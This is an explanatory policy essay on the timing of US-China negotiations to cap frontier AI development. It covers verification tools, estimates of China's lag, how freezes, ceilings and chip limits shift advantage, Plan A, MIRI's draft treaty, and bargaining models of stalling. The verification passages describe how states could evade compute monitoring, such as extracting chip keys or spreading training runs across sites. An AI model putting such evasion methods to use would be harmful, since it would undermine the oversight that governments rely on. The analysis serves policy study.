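# Who gains from delaying AI restraint talks when verification is available

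## What would be negotiated, and how far ahead is the leader?

In AI restraint talks, states would negotiate limits on how far or how fast they develop the most advanced artificial intelligence. The United States and China, whose companies build the most capable systems, have no such agreement. If they negotiate one, the date will matter as well as the terms, because a limit fixes the balance of power at the time of signing, and a year later the country behind may have caught up or fallen further back. A government that expects the balance to shift in its favor therefore has a reason to delay signing, even if it would prefer a limit to an unlimited race.

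A *cap* is an agreed limit on AI development. It could limit what AI systems can do, the computing power that goes into them, the hardware a country owns, or the speed of progress, and who gains depends a good deal on that choice. The *leader* is the state with the more capable AI, and the *laggard* is the rival behind it. At the end of 2026 the leader is the United States and the laggard is China, though their positions could change.

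An AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights. In a *training run*, a developer feeds text and other data through thousands of specialised chips, which adjust the weights over weeks or months until the model performs well. *Compute* is the computing power this takes. *Capability* is what the finished model can do, which testers estimate using benchmarks, or sets of scored tasks. More compute and better algorithms both generally increase capability, so limiting compute slows the growth of capability without stopping it.

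The laggard can learn the leader's methods through published research, staff who change employers, or copying, a process called *diffusion*. One form of copying is distillation, in which a developer asks a stronger model a great many questions and trains a weaker one on the answers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, alleges that major Chinese developers did this through proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. The committees are not neutral about how much of China's progress is borrowed. But if they are even partly right, the size of the gap depends on how well American companies guard their models as well as on how well Chinese companies build theirs.

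### What a verifier could check

A cap is worth little to a side that cannot tell whether the other is keeping to it. *Ready verification* means tools and procedures for checking compliance that both sides could use on the day they sign. It does not exist yet for most kinds of cap, so treating it as available is a hypothesis about the near future. Three reports provide a basis for judging how soon it might exist: Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies catastrophic risks from AI; Baker, Kulp and colleagues' *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), written for the policy research organisation RAND; and Harack, Trager and colleagues' *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), written for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

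The simplest check is for international inspectors to count the AI chips in data centres and install cameras to make sure that no declared chip leaves. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin immediately. The obstacle is that a government has to let foreigners into buildings it regards as strategic. A less intrusive method would locate each chip by having it exchange signals with servers at known places. The delay in the chip's replies limits how far away it can be. Each chip needs a secret key to prove its identity, and anyone who extracts the key can make the chip appear to be somewhere else. This method therefore has to wait for chips that are better protected against tampering.

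An inspector who knows that a data centre holds 10,000 chips may still not know whether they are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. For declared data centres, the reports propose *compute accounting*. The operator keeps a register of every job, the verifier confirms as many as possible, and both examine what is left over. Suppose that 10,000 chips run for 90 days, which makes 900,000 chip-days, and the verifier confirms jobs that used 880,000 of them. To rule out a forbidden run, the remaining 20,000 chip-days must be too few to complete one. Better algorithms keep lowering the number of chip-days such a run needs, and a cheat could spread a run over many sites so that each has only a small remainder. Scher and Thiergart regard both problems as central.

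They also describe a cruder safeguard, which limits what a data centre is able to do. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than answering users in text does. Inspectors could therefore let 128 chips communicate freely with each other but restrict their outside connection to a bandwidth that is enough for text and too low for a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would take only minor modifications to existing technology and physical access to the site, and that inspectors would not need to see anyone's code.

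Finding out what work the chips are doing is harder, because the direct way is to inspect the models, data and code that each state most wants to hide. Baker and colleagues describe several technical methods. Security features built into a chip could record its activity for confidential analysis. Taps on the cables could intercept the data that chips send one another. A verifier could also rerun samples of the declared work on trusted machines to see whether the results match, and use power meters to check that the declared work accounts for the site's total activity. Some of the chip features are already common, but Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round all of these methods until research has advanced substantially.

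Estimates of how long that would take depend on how ambitious the scheme is. Scher and Thiergart single out one design, a tamper-resistant processor that sits beside an AI chip and can compare the chip's memory with the work its owner has declared. They think engineers could design and test a version in less than two years, but would then need more time to fit it to existing chips. Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computation but could after five years of serious effort, perhaps sooner. Their scheme needs purpose-built hardware in the data centres and a separate data centre, which both sides have examined and trust, to run the confidential checks.

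None of this would detect an undeclared site. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret buildings, because few companies make the chips and many small sites can train a model together. Their method inventories chips and then monitors every listed one, so it misses chips smuggled or hidden before the first count. To find those, a verifier has to rely on people. Baker and colleagues list whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence, with satellite images as a supplement. These need no new technology, so there is no completion date to wait for. Baker and colleagues call whistleblower programmes ready to implement, but how well they would work is unclear, because that depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal those people are.

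McGuire, who led US-China AI policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, is much more pessimistic, writing in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* (2026) that any agreement limiting China's AI would be impossible to verify. Harack and colleagues would largely agree about a rule on training runs that took effect tomorrow. They disagree with McGuire about whether that will last, and McGuire gives no technical reason why it should. But the optimistic forecasts count from the start of serious work, so the wait has shortened since their publication only if governments have done some of that work. Five years of work starting in January 2027 would finish at the end of 2031. Rough verification could be ready well before then for a limit on the number of chips in declared sites, if both governments admitted inspectors, but not for a limit on what a model can do.

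### How far behind is China?

Testers usually express the gap in months. They take the laggard's best model, find the leader's first equally good model, and count the time between the two releases. McGuire puts China eight months behind. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing office, reached the same number when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model (CAISI 2026). CAISI's method explains much of the disagreement among other estimates.

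CAISI used test results to estimate each model's capability and each task's difficulty, assuming that the difference between the two determines the model's probability of solving the task. DeepSeek V4 scored about 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1,260. Every 200 points triple the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds were roughly twelve times those of V4. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, however, V4 matched American models that were only about two months old. CAISI had committed to its list of tests in advance, and some of them were not public.

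How far open models appear to lag generally seems to depend on whether the test is private or public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the lag of open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) at 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones. A developer can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, and the questions may leak into the training data.

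Estimates also differ in what they compare. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. Other estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones. This is a fair proxy for the gap between the countries because the best open-weight models are Chinese, though some strong Chinese models are closed. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average open-weight lag at four months for January to May 2026.

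The lag looks longer in cybersecurity. Epoch AI puts it at six to seven months as of October 2026. The House committees said in November that the assumption of a safe six-month lead no longer holds in that field. They cite an American developer's finding that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model from five months earlier. The two lag estimates differ by only a month or two, and the committees are as alarmed by what the Chinese model can do as by the length of the lag.

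A single release can greatly change the apparent gap. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on a popular leaderboard for text models, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the assumed American lead of six to twelve months might have collapsed. Within a week, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported harder tests by British and American government testers. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. On 41 tasks involving real software flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest American models did so in about 20.

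Percentages are even easier to misread. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, reported in October that the performance gap was around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. A gap that small is compatible with a lag of many months. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 came within three points of GPT-5.5 on every mathematics contest because both models were close to full marks, but on a private programming test DeepSeek V4 scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent.

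The *gap trend* is whether the laggard is closing on the leader or falling further behind. Because different methods give different gap sizes, the trend is clearest when one measurer repeats the same measurement. Epoch AI has done this for open-weight models overall, as has yaroslavvb in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, using a general score called the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The UK's AI Security Institute has done it for cybersecurity in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. ChinaTechNews reports a series from analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).

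| Series | Earlier gap | Later gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, open-weight models overall | about 3 months (October 2025) | 4 months (January to May 2026) |
| AISI, open-weight models in cybersecurity | 6–10 months (most of 2025) | 4–7 months (mid-2026) |
| yaroslavvb, open-weight models overall | nearly 10 months (December 2024) | 2–3.5 months (mid-2026) |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, Chinese models' scores | 10–15% (average over the preceding year) | 6% (June 2026) |

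Most of these series narrowed up to the summer of 2026, but the trend since then is less clear. In cybersecurity, AISI found a lag of four to seven months in the summer, and Epoch AI found six to seven months in October. These figures give no sign of further narrowing, though they come from different tests. Chan and Castillo (2026), in *As the world debates the risks of AI*, reported for the Associated Press in September that China appeared to be erasing the American lead. But on 27 November Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, and cited export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese developers. The evidence supports little more than an estimated lag of three to nine months, with no clear trend.

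The gap in compute is far wider than the gap in capability. McGuire expects China to produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026, and Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* also treats access to compute, limited by export controls and a shortage of capital, as the main constraint on Chinese developers. Production understates what those developers can use, since they also buy American chips, rent them through cloud services and obtain smuggled ones. McGuire argues that closing these routes could stretch the American lead to 18 or 24 months. McGuire advocates tighter controls and does not show how the forecast was reached, but it explains why someone could accept that the lag is eight months and still expect time to favour the United States.

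All these measurements leave out unreleased models. If an American company waited three months to release a finished model and a Chinese company did not wait at all, a measured lag of four months would really be seven. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief AI scientist, warned in eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* that the gap may be widening because American companies have many models they have not released. It may also be widening because American companies now use AI to speed up the development of new models, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reports, and the strongest private models would do that work. Beijing can therefore only guess at the lead that a cap would preserve. Washington could ask its own companies, but it would have trouble proving its answer without showing what they have built.

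## Which side does each kind of cap favour?

A cap preserves the leader's lead only if it also stops the laggard. Many proposals set one limit for both countries, which lets the laggard keep advancing until it reaches that limit.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that every month of progress in AI development is the same size. The leader has reached month 24, the laggard has reached month 16, and each makes one month of progress per calendar month. A *freeze in place* stops each side where it stands, so the gap stays at eight months for as long as both comply. A *common ceiling* is a single level that neither side may pass. If the ceiling is at month 24, the leader has to stop at once and the laggard draws level after eight months. If it is at month 30, both sides advance for six months and the gap stays the same. The leader then stops with the laggard at month 22, and the laggard draws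 level eight months later, 14 months after the start. A higher ceiling keeps the leader ahead for longer, but both sides still end at the same level.

*Catch-up time* is how long the laggard would need to reach a leader that has stopped. In the example it equals the gap, because the laggard keeps its speed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), puts the real figure at around six months if the United States paused alone. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios of AI development, argued in an interview for 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that much Chinese progress is parasitic on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese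 ones too. Both claims can be true, because a leader that stops leaves months of finished work, which the laggard can keep copying until it draws level.

If each side may make only half a month of progress per calendar month, the lead would double by the testers' usual measure, the time between equally good models. The laggard would stay eight months of progress behind, but would need 16 calendar months to reach the point where the leader stood on the first day. If the limit binds only the side at the frontier and the laggard may continue at full speed, the laggard gains half a month of progress every month and draws level after 16 months.

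| Cap | Leader and laggard after 6 months | After 8 months | After 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 and 22 | 32 and 24 | 38 and 30 |
| Freeze in place | 24 and 16 | 24 and 16 | 24 and 16 |
| Common ceiling at month 24 | 24 and 22 | 24 and 24 | 24 and 24 |
| Common ceiling at month 30 | 30 and 22 | 30 and 24 | 30 and 30 |
| Half speed for both | 27 and 19 | 28 and 20 | 31 and 23 |
| Half speed for the leader only | 27 and 22 | 28 and 24 | 31 and 30 |

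The last row assumes that the laggard can advance without help. If it could only reproduce what the leader had done eight months earlier, it would never catch up with a leader that was still advancing. The gap would shrink to four months of progress and stay there. *America First*, an essay on American AI policy, raises the similar possibility that American companies might slow down together and still keep their lead, because open models elsewhere would slow down too. Its author calls this speculation.

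Some people who want to slow AI have a much looser speed limit in mind. Daniel Eth, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compares a pause to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to declining to attach a rocket engine to the car. Such a limit would have no effect until a country was about to accelerate sharply, most likely by using AI to do its AI research, so it would constrain the leader first.

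These caps also differ in what a verifier has to check. Under a freeze in place, any large training run breaks the rule, so nobody has to measure how good a model is. Small improvements to existing models would be hard to catch, though. Inspectors have more to do under a ceiling, because the laggard may train right up to the limit. They have to tell a permitted run from one that would go past it, and test the best models on both sides, including unreleased ones. Private models also complicate the choice of level. If the leader's best public model is at month 24 but the leader has a private one at month 27, a ceiling at 24 makes it shelve three months of work, while a ceiling at 27 puts the laggard 11 months from parity instead of eight. A speed limit requires the same tests repeatedly, on a scale of progress that both governments accept.

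### Limits on chips

A cap on hardware affects the gap in capability only indirectly. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) estimates that the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power and China 15 per cent, a ratio of five to one. The AI Futures Project, according to *Compute Forecast*, assumes 87 and 11 per cent for 2026, or about eight to one. A freeze on chip stocks would keep the ratio where it stood when the freeze began.

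Better algorithms can make up for missing chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a fivefold shortage of compute is worth about 18 months of progress in algorithms, since 3^1.5 is roughly 5. Chinese models are only three to nine months behind American ones, so this conversion must overstate how much the national stock of chips matters to the quality of the best model. Copying helps the Chinese developers, and American companies use a large part of their chips to serve customers. Under a chip freeze, both sides would keep improving their algorithms. The gap in capability could widen because American companies could run far more experiments, or narrow because Chinese companies could copy the results.

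The freeze would preserve the leader's advantage in quantity. If two countries have equally good models but one can run five times as many copies, that country is still ahead. So a common ceiling on capability would not by itself produce a tie, because the leader would still have more chips to run its models on.

An equal limit on chips would favour the laggard. Treat the United States' 75 per cent share and China's 15 per cent share as 75 and 15 units, and suppose each side may own 40. The United States would have to retire 35 units, while China could more than double its stock. A *fixed ratio* instead lets both stocks grow in proportion, for example to 150 and 30 units. The ratio is still five to one, but the difference has grown from 60 units to 120. Ratios only make sense for things that inspectors can count. A development path has no natural zero, so it would be meaningless to say that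 the leader at month 24 is one and a half times as advanced as the laggard at month 16. Who gains from a fixed ratio also depends on the ratio chosen, because five to one protects the leader, while one to one removes its lead in hardware.

Any limit on chips depends on an accurate first count. If China had five hidden units in addition to its declared 15, an agreed ratio of five to one would actually be less than four to one from the first day. A ratio also requires inspectors to track every new chip from the factory, because both stocks keep growing. Kokotajlo points out that smuggling could prevent even an honest government from accounting for all its chips, since Beijing cannot show inspectors smuggled chips it cannot locate.

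### Plan A

In *AI 2040* (covered in Axios' *First look*, 9 July 2026), the AI Futures Project recommends, but does not predict, a deal it calls Plan A. The United States and China would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every cognitive task, from 2030 to 2040.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text but is not one of its listed authors, explains how the deal would work in *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments locate their chips and put them in data centres that the other side may audit. Their companies then train models under a capability ceiling, which both countries raise together, at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they stop at roughly the level of the best human experts, while researchers work on making AI safe. In the terms of the example, Plan A is a common ceiling that rises slowly enough for the laggard to reach it.

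Other terms would help the laggard catch up. Companies would have to publish their architectures and training methods, though not their weights, so Chinese developers could read what they now have to infer or copy. Kokotajlo calls this a serious concession to China. An employee of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, writes in *Total research transparency would be nice* that the requirement would mean giving up a huge part of America's geopolitical lead.

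Kokotajlo's defence is that the United States would give up its lead in algorithms but keep its lead in compute. Tom Davidson gives the numbers in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. Before the deal, the United States has 80 per cent of the world's compute, China 8 per cent and everyone else 12 per cent. By 2040, the world's total has grown about ten-thousandfold and the shares are 35, 20 and 45 per cent. So Kokotajlo is right that the United States would keep a lead in compute, but its advantage over China would fall from ten to one to less than two to one.

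According to Alexander, the group thinks China might well agree to this, because its leaders would share some American fears about the speed of AI progress and, since they are losing the race, would benefit from an "enforced tie". This argument depends on China's leaders believing that they are losing. In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critic doubts that they believe this, noting that China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and many other technologies, and that its government may not think an eight-month lag in AI will ruin it. Kokotajlo replied that if China were catching up, it would have less reason to sign, but the United States would have more. Both accept that the side falling behind has more to gain from a tie, but they disagree slightly about whether China will be that side.

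The critic's other complaint is that Plan A has no procedure for deciding what to permit. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company makes a discovery that American regulators consider dangerous, and the two presidents bargain and threaten until both agree to ban it. Kokotajlo thinks even this would be better than the present situation, and is willing to adopt a better procedure if someone proposes one. The lack of a procedure matters for the balance of power because every increase in a moving ceiling would require a new negotiation, and either side could refuse an increase that helped its rival.

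### If Plan A collapsed

Davidson worries most about China's position if the deal fails. By then China would have made up most of its compute shortage and read all the published algorithms, so it would start a new race much stronger than it is today. Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the AI Futures Project itself gives the agreement roughly a 48 per cent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years.

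The group's remedy is *mutually assured compute destruction*. American companies would build their new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, within China's reach, and Chinese companies would build theirs in a country such as Canada. The chips would also need regular coded messages from the rival government to keep working. If the deal broke down, each side could destroy what the other had built since signing. Both would then fall back on stored chips, in the same proportions as before the deal. Davidson calculates that China's compute would go from about half that of the United States to about a tenth.

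That would reverse most of China's gain in hardware, but China would keep what it had learned about algorithms and, Davidson thinks, about making chips. The change in the ratio also gives China little incentive to carry out the threat. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy the American data centres only by losing its own, and would end up further behind than if it had done nothing. Davidson doubts that either government would destroy so much of its own economy.

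Even so, Davidson thinks the worry about China is far from decisive, because Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it raises the risk of Chinese dominance. Davidson would prefer a version that stays closer to the present balance of power, and separately suggests halting hardware growth and letting capability rise slowly through better algorithms. Davidson suggests this because a huge stock of chips would make any renewed race dangerously fast, but the halt would also keep the American advantage in compute near ten to one. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement calls a similar idea "Plan A*" and thinks it could gain 15 to 30 years. The American lead in algorithms would be less secure under such a plan, because algorithms leak more easily than chips.

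### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues would stop AI development much sooner. Their draft lets existing models stay in use but forbids any new training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, and it requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and that limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ban covers models that Chinese companies can already build. Governments would also restrict research on better algorithms, because otherwise the permitted runs would produce more capable models every year.

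Scher and colleagues say one drawback of the agreement is that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". For models already in use, however, the terms come closer to freezing each side's position. American companies could keep using their best models, while Chinese companies could not lawfully train equivalent ones from scratch because the training runs would exceed the limit. Chinese companies might narrow the gap by distilling American models in smaller runs, if the list of approved training methods allowed it. For new models, both sides would face the same limit on training runs, set so low that the American advantage in chips would hardly matter. About a thousand of the chips that American companies were using in 2023 could complete the largest permitted run in a month.

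The United States would therefore lose less of its present lead than the concession suggests, but it would lose nearly all of the lead's future value because it could no longer use its extra chips to reach superintelligence first. Scher and colleagues accept this because they think racing to superintelligence is a greater danger than any of the costs they list.

The draft would be demanding to verify. No one could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips outside a monitored site. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips, and governments would use interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to check on the researchers. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden research, which makes checking on them conceivable, but counting chips cannot show whether a researcher has stopped thinking about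 algorithms.

### Can one cap suit both capitals?

Friedman argues that the terms that would attract Beijing to Plan A, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up, are the most likely to repel Washington. If negotiators changed them to preserve a decisive American advantage, Beijing would see the deal as containment. Verification would not help, because a government that dislikes the distribution of power under a cap will dislike it just as much when inspectors can confirm it.

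There is some evidence for both halves of the dilemma. Anthropic, a leading American AI developer, argues in its scenarios for 2028 that the United States should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. The evidence on the Chinese side is mostly inference by outsiders. alesziegler, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, expects any pause to set an equal ceiling, because China has caught up in so many technologies since 1990 that it has no good reason to accept a subordinate position. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, reports a similar view from a commentator called Yishan, that China might accept equality but would not sign a deal that enshrined American superiority. If that is right, Mowshowitz thinks there are probably no terms both sides would accept, at least unless Washington got a lot in return, but also notes that many deals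 have looked impossible for this reason until the need for them became pressing.

Kokotajlo answers that negotiators can adjust the terms, adding something for the United States if the deal is too generous to China. This could resolve Friedman's dilemma because the two sides can hold different kinds of advantage, so one side's gain need not be the other's loss. Under Plan A, China would get models as good as America's, and the United States would keep more chips to run them on. Each government could tell its own public that it had secured something important. It is uncertain whether both would value those things enough, but the deal could also directly compensate the side that loses more. Friedman is still right that better monitoring equipment cannot settle the matter.

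### Who has a reason to wait?

*Stalling* means prolonging or avoiding talks in the hope of better terms later. Under a common ceiling, the leader has the stronger reason to stall. In the example, the leader keeps its eight-month lead until it stops at the ceiling, then loses that lead over the next eight months as the laggard catches up. If the ceiling is set at the leader's level on the day of signing, each month of stalling delays parity by a month. The laggard should want to sign early, unless it expects to overtake the leader.

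A freeze preserves the same eight-month gap whenever the two sides sign, as long as they advance at the same speed until then. Waiting helps the laggard if the gap is shrinking and the leader if it is growing. The laggard might also delay in the hope that the leader will offer a common ceiling instead. It would have a similar reason to resist an equal speed limit, which could double the time it needs to reach the leader's present level. The leader would want to postpone any speed limit if it expected AI to accelerate its own research soon.

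China has a clearer reason to delay a freeze on chip stocks, or a ratio based on present stocks. In the AI Futures Project's forecast of a world without a deal, China's share of compute rises from 11 per cent in 2026 to nearly 16 per cent by the end of the decade, while the American share falls to 84 per cent. By waiting, China would reduce the American advantage that a freeze locks in from about eight to one to about five to one.

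Kokotajlo guesses that the United States is less likely than China to end up wanting a deal, because a leading country tends to think things are going well. But he also thinks Chinese leaders probably believe time is on their side. If so, both governments could stall over a common ceiling, the United States to keep its lead and China because it expects to win without a deal.

This could get worse if some caps can be verified before others. Governments may be able to check chip counts first, and a cap on those would hold China to a fifth or less of American compute. The ceiling that would bring Chinese models level with American ones would have to wait for better tools. That gives Washington a reason to propose a chip count soon, and Beijing a reason to put off signing until inspectors can check a ceiling.

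## When does waiting improve a side's terms?

A government that stalls is betting that it will get a better deal later. Political scientists have worked out when such a bet is worth making, mostly by studying war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why wars happen when both sides could agree beforehand to whatever division a war would produce and avoid the harm of fighting. The same question applies to an AI race if it is costly and risky for both countries.

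In Fearon's model, two states, A and B, dispute something worth 1. A would win a war with probability p, and the war would cost them c_A and c_B. A will accept any share larger than p − c_A, which is what it expects from fighting. B will accept any deal that leaves A with less than p + c_B, so both prefer any deal between those limits to war. If A grows stronger, p rises and the whole range moves in A's favour.

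The terms of a deal depend on each side's *no-agreement outcome*, which in an AI race is what it expects to get if talks fail and both keep racing. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows that the same reasoning applies to coups, civil wars and other contests in which each side can use its power to secure a share at some loss.

### A numerical example

Suppose that advanced AI is worth 100 to the two countries together, and that racing for it destroys 20, perhaps through accidents and duplicated spending, with each side bearing half the loss. If talks ended for good today, the leader could expect 60 and the laggard 20. An agreement would save the 20 lost to racing. If the two split that evenly, the leader gets 70 and the laggard 30. Any other split that gives the leader between 60 and 80 would also leave both better off than no deal.

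A year later the balance may have shifted by 10 points in either direction.

| | Leader and laggard without a deal | Leader and laggard with a deal |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 60 and 20 | 70 and 30 |
| In a year, if the gap closes | 50 and 30 | 60 and 40 |
| In a year, if the gap widens | 70 and 10 | 80 and 20 |

The side whose position is improving gains 10 by waiting a year, whether it is ahead or behind, and its rival loses 10. But both sides keep racing during that year and may lose everything, for instance by losing control of an AI system or going to war. If r is the risk of that happening within the year, a side should wait only if (1 − r) times its later share is larger than its share today.

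If the gap is closing, the laggard chooses between 30 points now and an expected 40 × (1 − r) later, where r is the risk from waiting, so it waits if r is below 25 per cent. If the gap is widening, the leader chooses between 70 points now and an expected 80 × (1 − r) later, so it waits only if r is below 12.5 per cent. The leader should tolerate less risk because it has more to lose, and ten extra points would increase its share by only a seventh, compared with a third for the laggard. If the gap stays the same, waiting adds risk without improving either side's terms.

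These numbers are for a whole deal, including any compensation, not for a particular cap. A common ceiling without compensation might be worth much less than 70 to the leader, so the leader could hold out for a better offer even if delay weakened its bargaining position. The example also leaves out whatever the leader gains from being ahead during the year of delay.

### Why delay wastes value

Even when one side gains by waiting, the two together lose. Suppose the gap is closing and the year's risk is 5 per cent. Waiting is worth 38 to the laggard (95 per cent of 40) and 57 to the leader (95 per cent of 60). That adds up to 95, so they lose 5 between them by waiting.

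A better offer today could avoid this loss. The laggard needs at least 38 to give up waiting. The leader could get 60 by ending the talks today, so it can give the laggard up to 40 without doing worse. A deal today that gives the laggard between 38 and 40 therefore suits both.

The range is this narrow because the example assumes that the leader can immediately turn its present lead into a lasting advantage, as an attacking state might. An AI race could take years to decide, and the lead would be shrinking during that time. The leader's alternative to a deal now would then be the 57 it would get by waiting, so it could offer the laggard as much as 43. It would also struggle to make the laggard accept 30 by threatening to walk out. A year later, the leader would still prefer a deal worth 60 to the 50 it could expect without one, so the laggard could count on it to return to the talks.

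Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is already the rational choice for each state. Even if they are right, that may not bring a deal closer. In the example, both sides always prefer some deal to a race, but the laggard still has a reason to wait if the leader offers it only 30.

### What could prevent an early deal?

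Negotiators may have no terms available that both sides would accept. Suppose they can choose only between a freeze worth 30 to the laggard and a common ceiling worth 45. Fearon doubts that indivisible terms explain many wars, because states can usually add payments or bring in other issues. Powell notes that the two sides could also draw lots. A 60 per cent chance of the ceiling and a 40 per cent chance of the freeze would give the laggard 39 on average and the leader 61. But the laggard would do better to resume waiting if the draw produced the freeze, and the leader would do better to walk out if it produced the ceiling. Powell concludes that the real obstacle in such cases is that neither side can bind itself to accept the result.

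When two sides sign a deal while power is shifting, the side gaining power may later demand new terms, and no court can hold it to the old ones. A leader facing a laggard that is growing stronger knows this before it signs. Fearon uses the same problem to explain preventive war. In his account, a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it does not expect the rival to attack.

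Powell calculates how large the shift has to be. Let M₁ be what the rising side could secure without a deal, M₂ what the declining side could secure, and B the total value at stake. If the future counts as much as the present, bargaining breaks down when

M₁(next year) − M₁(today) > B − [M₁(today) + M₂(today)].

A deal is impossible when the shift in power is larger than the amount an agreement would save. In the example, the laggard's no-agreement outcome rises by 10 and an agreement saves 20, so a deal is possible. If that outcome were about to jump from 20 to 45, the laggard could not credibly promise to leave the leader more than 55, so the leader would rather end the talks today and take 60.

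A concession can itself shift bargaining power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad, and a war followed that both countries wanted to avoid. Fearon suggests that the Finns refused largely because they did not trust Stalin not to use the islands to press for more. The side ahead in AI might fear a common ceiling for the same reason, since a rival that has caught up can bargain harder over everything else.

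The two governments may also disagree about how the gap will change. Suppose that Beijing expects it to close, Washington expects it to widen, and both put the year's risk at 5 per cent. Beijing then wants at least 38 today and Washington at least 76, a total of 114 when only 100 is available. No deal can satisfy both unless they put the risk at about 17 per cent or more.

Fearon describes a similar disagreement before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, when the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning added up to more than 100 percent. Japan's leaders knew how good their forces were, but explaining how they expected to win would have made winning harder. Washington would have a similar problem with unreleased AI models. Hard bargaining may not correct such beliefs either. Fearon knew of no clear case in which a rival's firmness in a crisis led leaders to lower their estimate of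 their own chances in a war.

### McGuire's case for widening the lead first

McGuire wants the United States to improve its terms by widening its AI lead over China. He sees three ways to change Beijing's attitude to a deal. Washington could loosen export controls and let China catch up, wait for a disaster that frightens Chinese leaders into cooperating, or tighten the controls to increase its lead. He recommends the last. He expects that Chinese leaders who saw a wide and growing gap would value even modest limits on American AI. They would also comply more reliably, he argues, because they would fear that the United States could use its better models to detect cheating and retaliate.

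McGuire supports this with the history of nuclear arms control in *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China* (Council on Foreign Relations, September 2026). Most of the treaties Washington signed with Moscow came at a time of overall parity and preserved it. In 1972, SALT I froze missile numbers with the Soviet Union ahead but did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, where the United States was ahead.

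The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 was much less even. The Soviet Union eliminated 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and the treaty left out the sea- and air-launched missiles in which the Americans had the advantage. McGuire argues that the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, accepted these terms because he had decided that his country could not afford to continue the arms race. He finds no case in which a trailing state accepted limits on a strategically critical technology before reaching parity or concluding that it had lost.

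This history fits the bargaining model, in which a state that expects its position to worsen should settle. But nearly all of the history comes from one rivalry. SALT I also suggests an alternative to McGuire's plan, because each side kept a different advantage and neither had to admit defeat before agreeing.

McGuire's strategy depends on whether tighter controls would widen the gap. In a July 2026 interview for the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, he said that China was not falling further behind and was using every available means to keep the gap at six to eight months. The White House says that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. McGuire concludes that China has become more dependent on American technology, which suggests that losing access would hurt it. But China's success in obtaining that technology suggests that access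 would be difficult to cut off.

Suppose, in the example, that the year's risk is 5 per cent and that trying to widen the gap will lead to the 80/20 deal if it succeeds and the 60/40 deal if it fails. Washington should wait only if it thinks the chance of success is above 68 per cent. If failure would merely leave the gap where it is, a 37 per cent chance is enough.

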